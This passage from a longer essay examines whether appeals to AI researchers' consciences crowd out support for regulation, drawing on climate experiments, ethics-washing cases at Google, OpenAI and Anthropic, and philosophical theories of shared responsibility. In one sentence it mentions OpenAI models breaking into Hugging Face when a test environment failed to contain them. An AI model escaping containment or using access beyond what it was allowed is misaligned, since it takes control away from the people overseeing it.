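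They complain that the i-frame achieves little, and a comparison of American trials supports them. Nudges reported in academic journals changed behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points, but those that government nudge units ran on a large scale changed it by only 1.4 points. Their more serious complaint is that people who keep looking for individual solutions come to see the problem itself as individual, which suits companies that would rather avoid regulation.

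An appeal to AI researchers to refuse dangerous work belongs to the i-frame, and a law requiring a licence to train a frontier model belongs to the s-frame. A law protecting whistleblowers is harder to classify because it changes the rules so that individuals can act on their consciences.

Critics have turned this difficulty into a general objection. *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) reviews several replies, including one by the philosophers Michael Brownstein, Daniel Kelly and Alex Madva. Many real policies fit both frames. People also have to demand new rules, vote for them and obey them, and their personal choices can show politicians what the public will accept. Drawing a sharp line between the frames may even create the rivalry that Chater and Loewenstein fear, by teaching people that supporting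 one approach counts against the other.

The reply about demand is the strongest, because no system changes its own rules, but Chater and Loewenstein can accept most of it. *Costly Distractions*, which they wrote with Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, calls the two perspectives complementary in principle but argues that they can still compete for limited attention. The remaining disagreement is a factual one about whether they do.

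### Experiments that found crowding out

Crowding out happens when attention to individual solutions reduces support for policy. In the five experiments of *Costly Distractions*, people who had just seen individual solutions to a problem proposed more individual solutions of their own. They also held individuals more responsible, relative to governments, than people who had seen systemic solutions. Ghasemi and colleagues suspect that some of this came from asking people for ideas, since participants may have repeated the kind they had just read.

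Loewenstein, David Hagmann and Emily Ho published six earlier experiments in 2019. They asked people to imagine being a policymaker who could introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could only accept or reject the tax. Others could also choose a nudge that would put households on a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. In an experiment with 201 people, 70 percent supported the tax when it was the only option, but only 55 percent did when the nudge was also available, even though they could choose both. An experiment with 800 people found smaller falls in support of about 8 percentage points, which might have been due to chance.

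The next experiment, with 802 people, ruled out the possibility that participants just disliked choosing two policies. Adding the green nudge cut support for the tax from 45 to 26 percent, while adding a nudge about pensions made no difference. People with expertise were also affected. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, 76 percent supported the tax if they considered it before the nudge, and 59 percent if they considered the nudge first.

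The effect was also easy to remove. In the last experiment, 60 percent of people who considered the nudge first supported the tax, compared with 72 percent of those who also learned how little the nudge would achieve. This information hardly changed how much people liked the nudge.

Participants in these experiments took no action to reduce their own emissions. The nudge was a government policy, so the results show that a cheap remedy can displace an expensive one, which supports only part of the distraction argument.

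After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, a Japanese campaign urged households to save electricity. About four years later, Seth Werfel, then a graduate student at Stanford, surveyed some 12,000 people in Japan and gave half of them a checklist of energy-saving steps to tick. Stanford University's *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017) reports that those who got the checklist were about 13 percent less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. They were also more likely to think individual action mattered more than government action.

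Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not already received it. Those who ticked the most boxes turned most sharply against government action, apparently because they felt they had done enough. Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* quotes the psychologist Susan Clayton, who compares this to jogging and then deciding you don't need to skip dessert.

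More recent work has found the same pattern for political activity. Stanford University's *Why common climate messaging often backfires* (2025) describes a survey of nearly 4,000 Americans, some of whom learned which of 21 lifestyle changes do most for the climate. Those who did became more committed to the effective changes, such as eating less beef, but less committed to voting for pro-climate candidates or joining demonstrations.

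### Experiments that found little or the opposite

Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, gave a similar checklist to Americans and varied how they described the tax. Among 3,182 people, the checklist slightly reduced average support for a tax that would cost the average consumer $60 a month, by 0.16 standard deviations (*d* = 0.16). When the description said that industry would pay, the checklist had no detectable effect.

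Their second experiment, with 1,599 people, used only the tax that fell on consumers. Half of those who saw no checklist supported it. Support was 45 percent among people who only filled in the checklist, a difference that could have been chance, and 57 percent among people who also wrote about how their actions reflected their values, their identity and their views on how people should behave. The checklist alone seems to make people feel that a costly tax is unfair because they already do so much. Connecting the same actions to their values makes the tax look like another way to act on those values.

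*Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined 22 studies and found that personal action had almost no effect on support for policy on average (*d* = −0.01). Two opposing effects may be cancelling out. The Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior* reports that reminding Americans of what they had already done for the climate made them feel more strongly that they had done enough, but also made them feel more like environmentalists.

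Ghasemi and colleagues tested for crowding out by varying how many individual and systemic climate policies people read about, in samples of 303 Iranians, 308 Australian students and 624 other Australian adults. This made no significant difference to support for government policy or to how much responsibility people assigned to the government. The only sign of crowding out was a correlation in the third sample, where people who said they came across more individual solutions in daily life were slightly less supportive of climate policy.

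To compare these results, suppose half of a population supports a tax and opinions follow a bell curve. Excluding the pension questions, the six nudge experiments gave a pooled *d* of 0.30, which would reduce support to about 38 percent. The two checklist experiments by Sparkman and colleagues gave a *d* of 0.12, which would reduce it to about 45 percent. The estimate by Maki and colleagues would leave it between 49 and 50 percent.

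Crowding out therefore seems to happen mainly when a policy looks expensive and something cheaper looks good enough. The argument's opening premise is probably false as a general rule about human attention. But the experiments mostly measured opinions within minutes, in surveys where nothing was at stake, so they could miss the effects of a campaign that ran for years.

### How far this applies to AI researchers

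Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether appeals to AI researchers' consciences reduce support for regulation among researchers or the public. The climate studies are the closest substitute, though not a very close one.

The biggest difference between AI researchers and motorists is power. A typical American causes about 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year out of a world total of roughly 38 billion, so eliminating one person's emissions would reduce the total by less than one part in 2 billion. A few dozen specialists who refused together might stop a frontier AI company's largest training run, while drivers have no comparable power over BP. Researchers also know things the public doesn't, as Daniel Kokotajlo did about OpenAI's exit agreement, whereas a motorist has no inside information to reveal. The premise that individuals lack the power to fix the problem still holds for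 most researchers acting alone, but it is much weaker for a group.

Researchers who protest also tend to ask for policy, as Coxon and the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* did. Stanford University reports that Werfel said it would be "way too strong" to apply his findings to people who devote their lives to such a cause and campaign for government action. Some evidence suggests that personal action can lead to political action. Sparkman and colleagues mention a small experiment, with 125 people, in which those asked to adopt a new environmentally friendly habit for three weeks became more likely to contact their senator about climate change.

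But we hear only about the researchers who speak out. Someone who quietly turns down a job at a frontier AI company may feel that she has done her share and never write to a legislator, and nobody has counted how many people do this.

AI companies also seem unlikely to gain from talk of conscience in the way that drinks companies gained from talk of litter. Keep America Beautiful's backers paid to spread their message, whereas OpenAI and Google used contracts to stop former employees from criticising them. Companies that expected public acts of conscience to protect them from regulation would have little reason to suppress those acts. AI companies may well benefit, however, from conscientious employees who stay, and from ethics programmes that publicise such employees.

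If crowding out happens inside AI companies, it is most likely among people who stay to do safety work. They can point to a personal contribution, they believe it helps, and they could lose their jobs and much of the value of their shares in a long moratorium. These conditions are close to those in which the checklist reduced support for a tax. Joe Carlsmith, who still argued for strong restraint after joining Anthropic, is a counterexample, though not a typical one.

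A voter who reads about Coxon has done nothing herself, so she has no reason to feel that she has done enough. But she might conclude that brave insiders are handling the problem, as people in the nudge experiments apparently thought a green default would achieve much of what a tax would. Following the remedy from those experiments, a campaigner who praises a resignation can add that the company will probably train the same model on nearly the same day. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, gives the related advice to present personal actions as steps towards a larger goal.

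Stressing personal choice takes time away from changing institutions, whatever its psychological effects. A campaigner who spends a month persuading engineers to resign can't spend that month persuading legislators. Stanford University cites an estimate that one vote in a recent Canadian election could do more than 20 times as much for the climate as skipping a long flight. No comparable estimate exists for AI. If a researcher's testimony to a parliamentary committee does more to reduce the risk than her refusal to write code, campaigners should ask her to testify. She could often do both, and her refusal might make her testimony more convincing.

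Social scientists could test some of this fairly cheaply. They could ask a random half of the staff at several frontier AI companies to list what they have personally done to reduce catastrophic risk, then ask all the staff whether they would support a law that could stop their own employer's next training run. The survey would need more than 2,000 respondents to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Sparkman and colleagues found for the checklist. That is well above the number of people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

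## Ethics washing: how companies can use their employees' principles

AI companies can benefit a good deal when conscientious employees stay rather than resign in protest. A respected safety researcher makes her company look careful to recruits, investors and legislators, whether or not anyone there follows her advice. If nobody does, the company may be engaged in ethics washing, a display of ethical concern that improves an organisation's reputation or wards off regulation without changing its conduct.

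Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, compares ethics washing to getting a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor, but the employees who vouch for an AI company may be honest. Ethics washing works best when they are sincere, because outsiders would eventually see through people who were pretending. So a safety team's good intentions don't clear its employer of ethics washing.

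### How to tell a weak programme from a sham

Four questions help to separate real safety programmes from displays.

- Does the programme have authority, so that other teams must consult it and act on what it finds?
- Does it have its own budget, including staff and computing power?
- Can it stop a release, and has it ever done so?
- Can people outside the company check its work?

These questions about a safety team's power are more useful than asking whether the team exists, because a careless company can easily hire a team but would hate to give it power. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose half of all AI companies are careful. All the careful ones have a safety team, and so do 80 percent of the careless ones, since a team is good publicity. Learning that a company has a team then raises the chance that it is careful only from 50 to 56 percent. Now suppose 60 percent of careful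 companies let the team stop a release, and only 5 percent of careless ones do. Learning that a company's team has this power raises the chance from 50 to 92 percent.

A programme can fail all four tests without being a sham. If two companies have safety teams that can only give advice, one might say so while the other tells investors that its team is a reason to trust its models. The teams are equally weak, but only the second company is taking credit for a check that doesn't exist.

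### Ethics as a substitute for law

Wagner (2018) argues in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* that governments as well as companies find ethics convenient. Policymakers agree that they must do something about a new technology but can't agree on what. An ethics code lets them act without provoking a conflict, because nobody can enforce the promises companies make under it.

He describes a conference at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind was then in trouble for receiving the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government.

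His other example is the European Commission, which in 2018 planned to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asks why it didn't just enforce the rights in the charter. Someone whose rights a company violated could not sue it for breaking a guideline. The Commission also threatened stricter rules without saying what would trigger them, so companies would apparently have to break the guidelines often and publicly before the Commission made any rules binding.

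In that case the escape was temporary, since the EU adopted a binding AI Act in 2024. The guidelines may have delayed the law or helped lead to it. Wagner's argument is hard to test because nobody can observe the law that a government would have passed without an ethics code to offer.

Wagner proposes six minimum criteria for a serious programme. The programme should involve outsiders early, accept independent oversight, explain its decisions, justify its choice of standards, never replace legal rights, and state what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. He mentions neither budgets nor the power to stop a product, so a company could meet all six with a well-documented committee that it always overrules.

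Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that ethics washing is a growing problem but thinks its critics have started to dismiss ethics itself. She calls this ethics bashing and traces it to three misunderstandings. Critics treat moral philosophy as a cover for bad behaviour, as a rival to political organising, or as academic theory with no practical use. Bietti replies that moral philosophy is a way of judging between policies, and that people can use it to question whether companies should regulate themselves at all.

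She is right that critics need ethics, because calling a safety team a sham is already a moral judgement. Ethics bashing also does practical harm, because a company gains no credit for giving its safety team real power if the public treats every such team as a fraud. Harcourt adds that condemning AI can flatter the people who condemn it. He calls this "us-washing", and his examples include consumers, whose own appetites helped create the chatbots they complain about.

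### What conscientious staff can get done

Three groups of researchers have asked people inside technology companies what happens when they raise ethical concerns. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) is based on interviews with 17 people, most of them "ethics owners" formally responsible for the subject at companies with more than 1,000 employees. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people, mainly ethics staff. The researchers had approached more than 150, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) is based on a survey of 115 software engineers and interviews with 21 of them. None of these samples was random, so they show how objections succeed or fail but not how often.

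Ethics staff mostly lacked authority. Product managers controlled the time and money and were responsible for launch dates. A senior research leader told Metcalf and colleagues that if an ethics process is just a roadblock, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to". Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers at large companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible-AI team at their own company.

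The staff had no authority, so they had to rely on persuasion. A researcher whom Ali and colleagues call Kate avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. This can work when the remedy improves the product, but it is useless when the right decision is not to build it. Some employers also demanded numerical proof. An intern's team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful content alone than by slowing its spread, and the intern never saw anyone manage it. In *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) found from 75 interviews that ethics work gained some legitimacy when it relied on measurement and automation. This puts people who worry about extinction at a disadvantage, because they have no past cases to count.

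The engineers in the 2022 survey did best with small objections. One reported a safety problem in software that simulated cranes, and his employer investigated at once and found a data error. When the same engineer objected to a feature that rounded off map coordinates and so would have denied some people flood insurance, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. Another engineer, who worked for a payday lender, objected to payday lending itself but saw no point in complaining, because "you're actually asking to shut down the business". A researcher who thinks her company should not be building superintelligence has the same kind of objection as the payday lender's engineer.

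Some refusals did work. An engineer working on hospital software refused to put patients at risk by rushing an update and told his manager to discipline or fire him. The managers reconsidered. After one contractor resigned, he heard that the client had cancelled his project. But when another engineer turned down a contract, the company hired someone else.

Savings made it easier to object, while dependants and work visas made it harder. Several people also found it harder to object to a friendly boss, which may matter at AI companies where colleagues are close and share a mission. Many developers seem to go along with work they later regret. In a survey of 421 developers reported by IT Brew (2026), over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

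Ali and colleagues don't think ethics washing fully describes what they found, because ethics staff did sometimes change products. But their success depended on whom they knew, and frequent reorganisations broke up those relationships; one intern had three bosses in three months. The companies had in effect made ethics the personal responsibility of their ethics staff. One man who had started his company's ethics programme left because he expected to end up as a whistleblower with no protection. A few interviewees worked where products had to pass an impact assessment and a committee had to approve sensitive uses. They mostly liked this system, which relies less on any one person's courage.

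These studies deal mainly with privacy, bias and military work. Safety researchers at frontier AI companies often have more status than the people studied. Google and OpenAI both gave prominent researchers a mandate to study the dangers of AI, and both cases ended badly.

### Timnit Gebru and Google

Timnit Gebru was already well known when Google hired her. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini had shown that commercial face-analysis systems misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. By 2020 she and Margaret Mitchell were leading Google's Ethical AI team. That autumn the two of them, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from their training data. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names.

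Google and Gebru disagree about what happened next. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had been submitted for internal review a day before its deadline, though Google required two weeks. He said it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. By his account, Gebru said she would leave unless Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had reviewed the paper, and Google accepted her resignation. It ended her employment immediately because she had emailed colleagues that their work on diversity was pointless.

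Gebru said Google fired her. She had offered to discuss a leaving date if the company refused her conditions, but she had not resigned, and she lost access to her account while on holiday. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of the literature review. If his experience was typical, Google applied an unusual standard to a paper that criticised a technology the company was selling.

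The tests apply whether or not she resigned. In both accounts, managers could make an ethics team withdraw a research paper, and a team that can't publish its own criticism is unlikely to be able to stop a product. The team had staff and a budget, but outsiders could learn what it found only if Google let them, and Google was tightening its control. That December, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and had asked some authors to "strike a positive tone".

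More than a thousand Google employees signed a protest. Sundar Pichai apologised for the distrust caused by Gebru's departure, though not for the decision. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. The paper came out the next month and became one of the most cited criticisms of language models. The episode did not suppress the paper's argument, but it may have served as a warning to other ethics staff, since many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed brought up Gebru as an example of the risks.

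### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its goal was to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had "secured to date".

That wording made the promise smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI's computing power had tripled every year, 20 percent of what it had in July 2023 would have been under 7 percent of the total a year later and about a quarter of 1 percent by the end of the four years.

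The team apparently didn't get even that. Fortune reported in May 2024 that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, it had never received close to 20 percent and OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Sutskever and Leike left that month. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it and said that spreading its members across other research groups would serve the same goals.

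The team had more status than any ethics group in the interview studies, because one of its leaders was OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI had also made it a specific promise of resources. But it was a research group with no authority to stop a release, and no outsider could check how much computing power it received.

The team did real work. It published research on whether weak models can supervise stronger ones, and OpenAI offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers. Nothing public shows that the executives meant to break their promise when they made it. Still, the promise improved OpenAI's reputation and attracted recruits, and according to Fortune, the company did not deliver most of the computing power it had promised. OpenAI's handling of the 20 percent pledge therefore fits the definition of ethics washing, whatever the executives intended.

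### "Not a safe AI company"

Critics made a similar charge against Anthropic on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and racing to build AI that improves itself. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised the statement, which more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The share sale raised more than $81 billion, the most in history.

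The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls its signers a "rare coalition". They are, but that makes their agreement harder to interpret. They include AI safety researchers and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and these people can't agree on what a safe company would do. Igor Babuschkin, who also signed, runs another AI company, and the Fields medallists who signed have no special knowledge of how Anthropic works. A list of eminent signers impresses readers much as a company's list of eminent safety staff does.

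Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it, dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

Dario Amodei had given Anthropic's general answer to the first charge in September, when he argued that going too slowly would leave the wrong people in control of the technology. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement, writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that he isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than your rivals. But he thinks a company that makes this choice must do everything it can to change the situation that forces the choice. He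 complains that when an interviewer asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject. Amodei did publish a call for all the companies to slow down that same month, so he was doing something about the race, though less than Soares wants.

The charge about pausing is the most serious under the four tests. Anthropic's commitment to pause, which it dropped in February 2026, came closest to a limit that didn't depend on its executives' judgement at the time. The training delay that Amodei announced that November seems to have gone beyond what the company's remaining promises required. But Anthropic was free not to delay, so critics couldn't have held it to that decision as they could have held it to the old commitment.

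Anthropic does better on the other tests. It has moved staff to safety work and opened its internal data to METR, though its redactions limit what other outsiders can check. Its safety researchers also publicly contradict its image, as Evan Hubinger did after Coxon resigned. A programme that changes staffing and schedules is not ethics washing in the strict sense. But there is good evidence for the narrower charge that Anthropic looks safer than its safety staff can make it, and the best of that evidence comes from those staff.

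### Whether safety staff make other people careless

A safety team might also make a company more dangerous, and banking offers a precedent. In the early 2000s many American banks appointed chief risk officers and then sharply increased their holdings of new and untested derivatives. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) suggests two reasons. The risk officers favoured the derivatives because they wanted to maximise returns for a given level of risk. Having a risk officer may also have made other managers feel they had done their part. According to the University of Toronto, Pernell thinks the new post signalled that somebody else was handling risk, so managers policed themselves less.

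The first reason applies poorly to AI, since few safety researchers take the job to increase returns. The second applies better, because an engineer who knows that fifty colleagues are testing a model for dangerous behaviour may look less carefully herself. One director told Ali and colleagues that ethical problems "rarely surface" at his company because it was well managed. He had never consulted its fairness team, and academics had repeatedly criticised its algorithms for racial bias.

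### Whether visible safety work raises standards elsewhere

Defenders of safety programmes reply that competitors copy them. One of the ethics owners in Metcalf and colleagues' study wanted to start an ethical "race to the top", and Anthropic uses the same phrase for its strategy. There is some evidence of such copying. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had also asked the leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic does not deserve all the credit.

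Companies can copy a document much more easily than the power to stop a release. Metcalf and colleagues warn of "blinkered isomorphism", in which companies imitate one another's visible responses to scandals and so share blind spots. Companies rarely announce that they decided not to launch something, so their rivals seldom learn from those decisions.

Companies can also copy one another when they weaken their safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If Anthropic's pledges did raise its rivals' standards, dropping its commitment to pause may let those standards fall, and Anthropic would share responsibility for that too.

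Safety staff can make their programme more useful for others to imitate by publishing what it lacks as well as what it does. Jan Leike did not reveal that his team was short of computing power until after he had resigned. If OpenAI had let him publish each quarter how much of the promised 20 percent his team had received, outsiders could have judged whether OpenAI was keeping its promise while the team still existed, and researchers at other companies could have asked their own employers for the same figure.

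## Institutional responsibility: what companies and states can do that individuals cannot

Several people presumably contributed to OpenAI's failure to give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised. Executives announced the promise, managers turned down the team's requests, and directors could have asked how much the team was getting. When many people contribute to an outcome in different ways, it is hard to find anyone who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands.

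### Thompson and the problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, asked whether each official helped cause the outcome, and whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected the two usual responses of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole group.

This approach would fail if officials could excuse themselves by saying that someone else would have done the same thing. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson concludes that this excuse usually fails. It is often true in large organisations that someone else would have done the same, but if that cleared one official, it would also clear her replacement, who could point to the next candidate, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson's argument is about blame, so it doesn't show that the official's refusal would have changed anything.

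He also recommends describing outcomes narrowly. Perhaps nobody was responsible for the whole 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, but particular managers approved riskier pipes than their company's own standards allowed. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company may not be responsible for a catastrophe, but she can be responsible for leaving a worrying test result out of a report.

Even when investigators find every individual mistake behind a disaster, the mistakes often add up to much less than the disaster itself. Thompson proposes naming particular people in advance to watch how the organisation works and get its faults corrected, so that it is clear whom to blame if they neglect this. These overseers need to be both independent and knowledgeable, which is difficult because the people who know an industry best have usually worked in it.

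Overseers also need goals that don't conflict. The agency that regulated drilling in the Gulf of Mexico was also supposed to promote it, and the US government split the agency into three after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill. A government that wants to restrain its AI companies and also wants them to beat China's has a similar conflict.

The people who share responsibility for an AI system often work for different companies. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that third-party firms make many of the tools that agents use, and that these firms often fall outside the main categories of the EU's AI Act. Focusing on the model can also obscure the role of the people behind it. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, objects to the phrase "went rogue" because it leaves out the people who supplied the model's data, wrote its principles and set the thresholds for its tests. When OpenAI's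 models broke into Hugging Face, for instance, people had chosen the test and built the environment that failed to contain the models.

### Whether a company itself can be responsible

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran it, but the law held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the harm. The philosopher Christian List discusses the case in *Group Responsibility* (2019), which builds on *Group Agency* (2011), his book with Philip Pettit. List and Pettit think the company itself could be responsible.

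List's argument has three steps.

1. Anyone who can make moral judgements and act on them, has the relevant information and controls her own choices is fit to be held responsible.
2. A well-organised company can meet the same conditions through its procedures, while a crowd of pedestrians can't.
3. So a company can be responsible for what it does, and its responsibility need not equal the sum of its members' responsibility.

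A frontier AI company seems able to bear responsibility, because it publishes principles, holds the test results and can decide not to train a model. Thompson observes that officials who say they had no choice usually had options but disliked them. The same may be true of company leaders who say that competition leaves them no choice.

The third step is the least obvious. List illustrates it with a court of three judges, but the same thing could happen at an AI company. Suppose its rule is to release a model only if the model gives no help with weapons, is honest with testers and is safe from theft, and three executives vote on each condition.

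| | No help with weapons | Honest with testers | Safe from theft | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Executive 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Executive 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the rule |

If the company follows the majority on each condition, it releases a model that all three executives think it should hold back, so the decision belongs to the company in a way it doesn't belong to any of them.

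But this hardly clears the executives, each of whom thought the model unsafe and could have said so before the release. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, complain that Thompson and Pettit are too quick to find shortfalls in individual responsibility. That seems right about three executives, but less convincing about a company with thousands of employees, most of whom see only their own part of the work.

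If companies can be responsible, states can punish them with fines or limits on what they may do. List also suggests that a powerful organisation should get a licence only after showing that it has the procedures a responsible agent needs. Licensing matters more than fines for catastrophic risk because it comes before the harm.

A researcher can't hand her responsibility over to the company. List says that individuals may also be responsible if they knowingly carry out the group's decisions, authorise them or design the organisation. He counts shareholders among those who authorise, so a researcher with vested shares also has a small part in authorising the company's decisions.

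The chemist Louis Fieser, who led the development of napalm at Harvard, wanted to leave responsibility for its use to others. "Why should the investigator be called on to rule on the uses?" he asked about thirty years later. In *Ethical Responsibilities in Military-Related Work*, Contakes and Jashinsky (2016) argue that he could have foreseen attacks on civilians, since he had helped to develop firebombs that bats were meant to carry into Japanese cities. They separately examine the responsibility of Dow Chemical, which made napalm for the Vietnam War. Fieser was right that one chemist shouldn't decide how a country uses a weapon, but someone who wants institutions to decide should at least tell them what he knows.

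### Young and responsibility for unjust structures

Thompson and List both look for someone to hold to account. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought this approach works badly when people cause harm by behaving normally. Her main example was the clothing industry, where shoppers want cheap shirts, retailers press suppliers for lower prices, and factory owners cut wages to keep their contracts. Some owners break the law, but the workers would be badly off even if nobody did.

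*Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2006) argues that everyone who contributes to a social process that produces injustice shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is mainly forward-looking and doesn't imply guilt, unlike the accountability that Kutz assigns to people who take part in a group's wrongdoing. People can fulfill it only by acting together.

How much a person should do depends on four things, and an AI researcher scores fairly high on all of them.

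- **Power:** She has little influence over a company's strategy alone, but more than almost anyone outside it.
- **Privilege:** She benefits from the present arrangement through her salary and shares, and she can probably afford to lose some of that.
- **Interest:** She has as much interest in surviving as anyone else. Young thought that victims of injustice share responsibility too, because they have most to gain from change.
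- **Collective ability:** She belongs to a group that can already organise, as the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* showed.

On Young's theory, a researcher who resigns and does nothing more has not met her responsibility, because the race goes on. She might do better to stay and organise her colleagues, or to leave and campaign for a law. The theory doesn't settle which is better, and it gives her no special reason to avoid taking part in the race herself.

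The philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised a serious objection in her foreword to Young's posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). If people have a duty to act and don't, their failure eventually lies in the past, and it is odd to say that nobody may blame them for it. Young wanted to avoid blame because it makes people defensive. That is a good reason for campaigners to use blame sparingly, but it doesn't show that nobody deserves it.

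Young was also writing about existing injustice rather than the risk of disaster. Still, a few companies are exposing billions of people to a danger those people never accepted, and the companies' owners and staff receive much of the profit. Someone could reasonably call that unjust even if the disaster never comes.

### Whom AI experts hold responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that asked 272 experts who should deal with 24 risks from AI. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. This one ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all.

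The experts rated responsibility from 1 (none) to 5 (primary). Developers of general-purpose AI got a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations) got similar ratings for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3, although the experts considered this group and AI users the most vulnerable. One expert warned that giving responsibility to affected people risks "reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability", which is nearly the opposite of Young's view of victims.

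In this study, Saeri and colleagues let experts assign responsibility to seven types of actor: general-purpose developers, specialised developers, deployers, infrastructure providers, governance bodies, users and affected stakeholders. They defined each as an "entity", so a researcher at Anthropic counts only as part of a developer. Because the experts could not choose individual researchers, the study is not evidence that responsibility belongs to institutions rather than individuals. It shows which institutions the experts would hold responsible, but not how much responsibility they would give to the people inside them.

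The panel also included few people from the institutions it named. Among those who gave their type of employer, 4 percent worked at frontier AI companies and about 5 percent in government. Each rating combined judgments about who ought to act, who is able to act, and whose conduct contributes to the harm, so a high rating for developers could reflect any of the three.

Saeri and colleagues worry that when many actors share responsibility, it can end up held by nobody, which they call an "accountability sink". Their companion study of 200 of the world's largest listed companies, *Unmitigated?* (2026), found that companies in the roles experts judged most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it publicly. Among general-purpose developers, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination by AI, but only 15 percent acknowledged that AI might pursue goals in conflict with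 human ones. The sample excluded developers that were not yet public companies, so it provides little evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What institutions can do, and how they retreat

Some people conclude that institutions should replace individual conscience. They argue that since institutions can solve the problem and researchers can't, we should stop asking researchers to be brave and ask for laws instead.

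The case for laws is strong because a state can bind every company on its territory at once, so none of them falls behind the others by being careful. It can also demand documents that a journalist will never see, and it can fine a company or shut it down. Even fairly mild rules can have an effect. Britain made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions without requiring them to cut emissions, and those companies still cut them by about 8 percent relative to European peers, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite.

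But the argument assumes that institutions will use these powers and keep using them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known example of an AI company binding itself. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a third version that dropped the unilateral commitment (Anthropic, 2026). The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, published risk reports and some external review. By the end of May, the company had revised the policy three more times.

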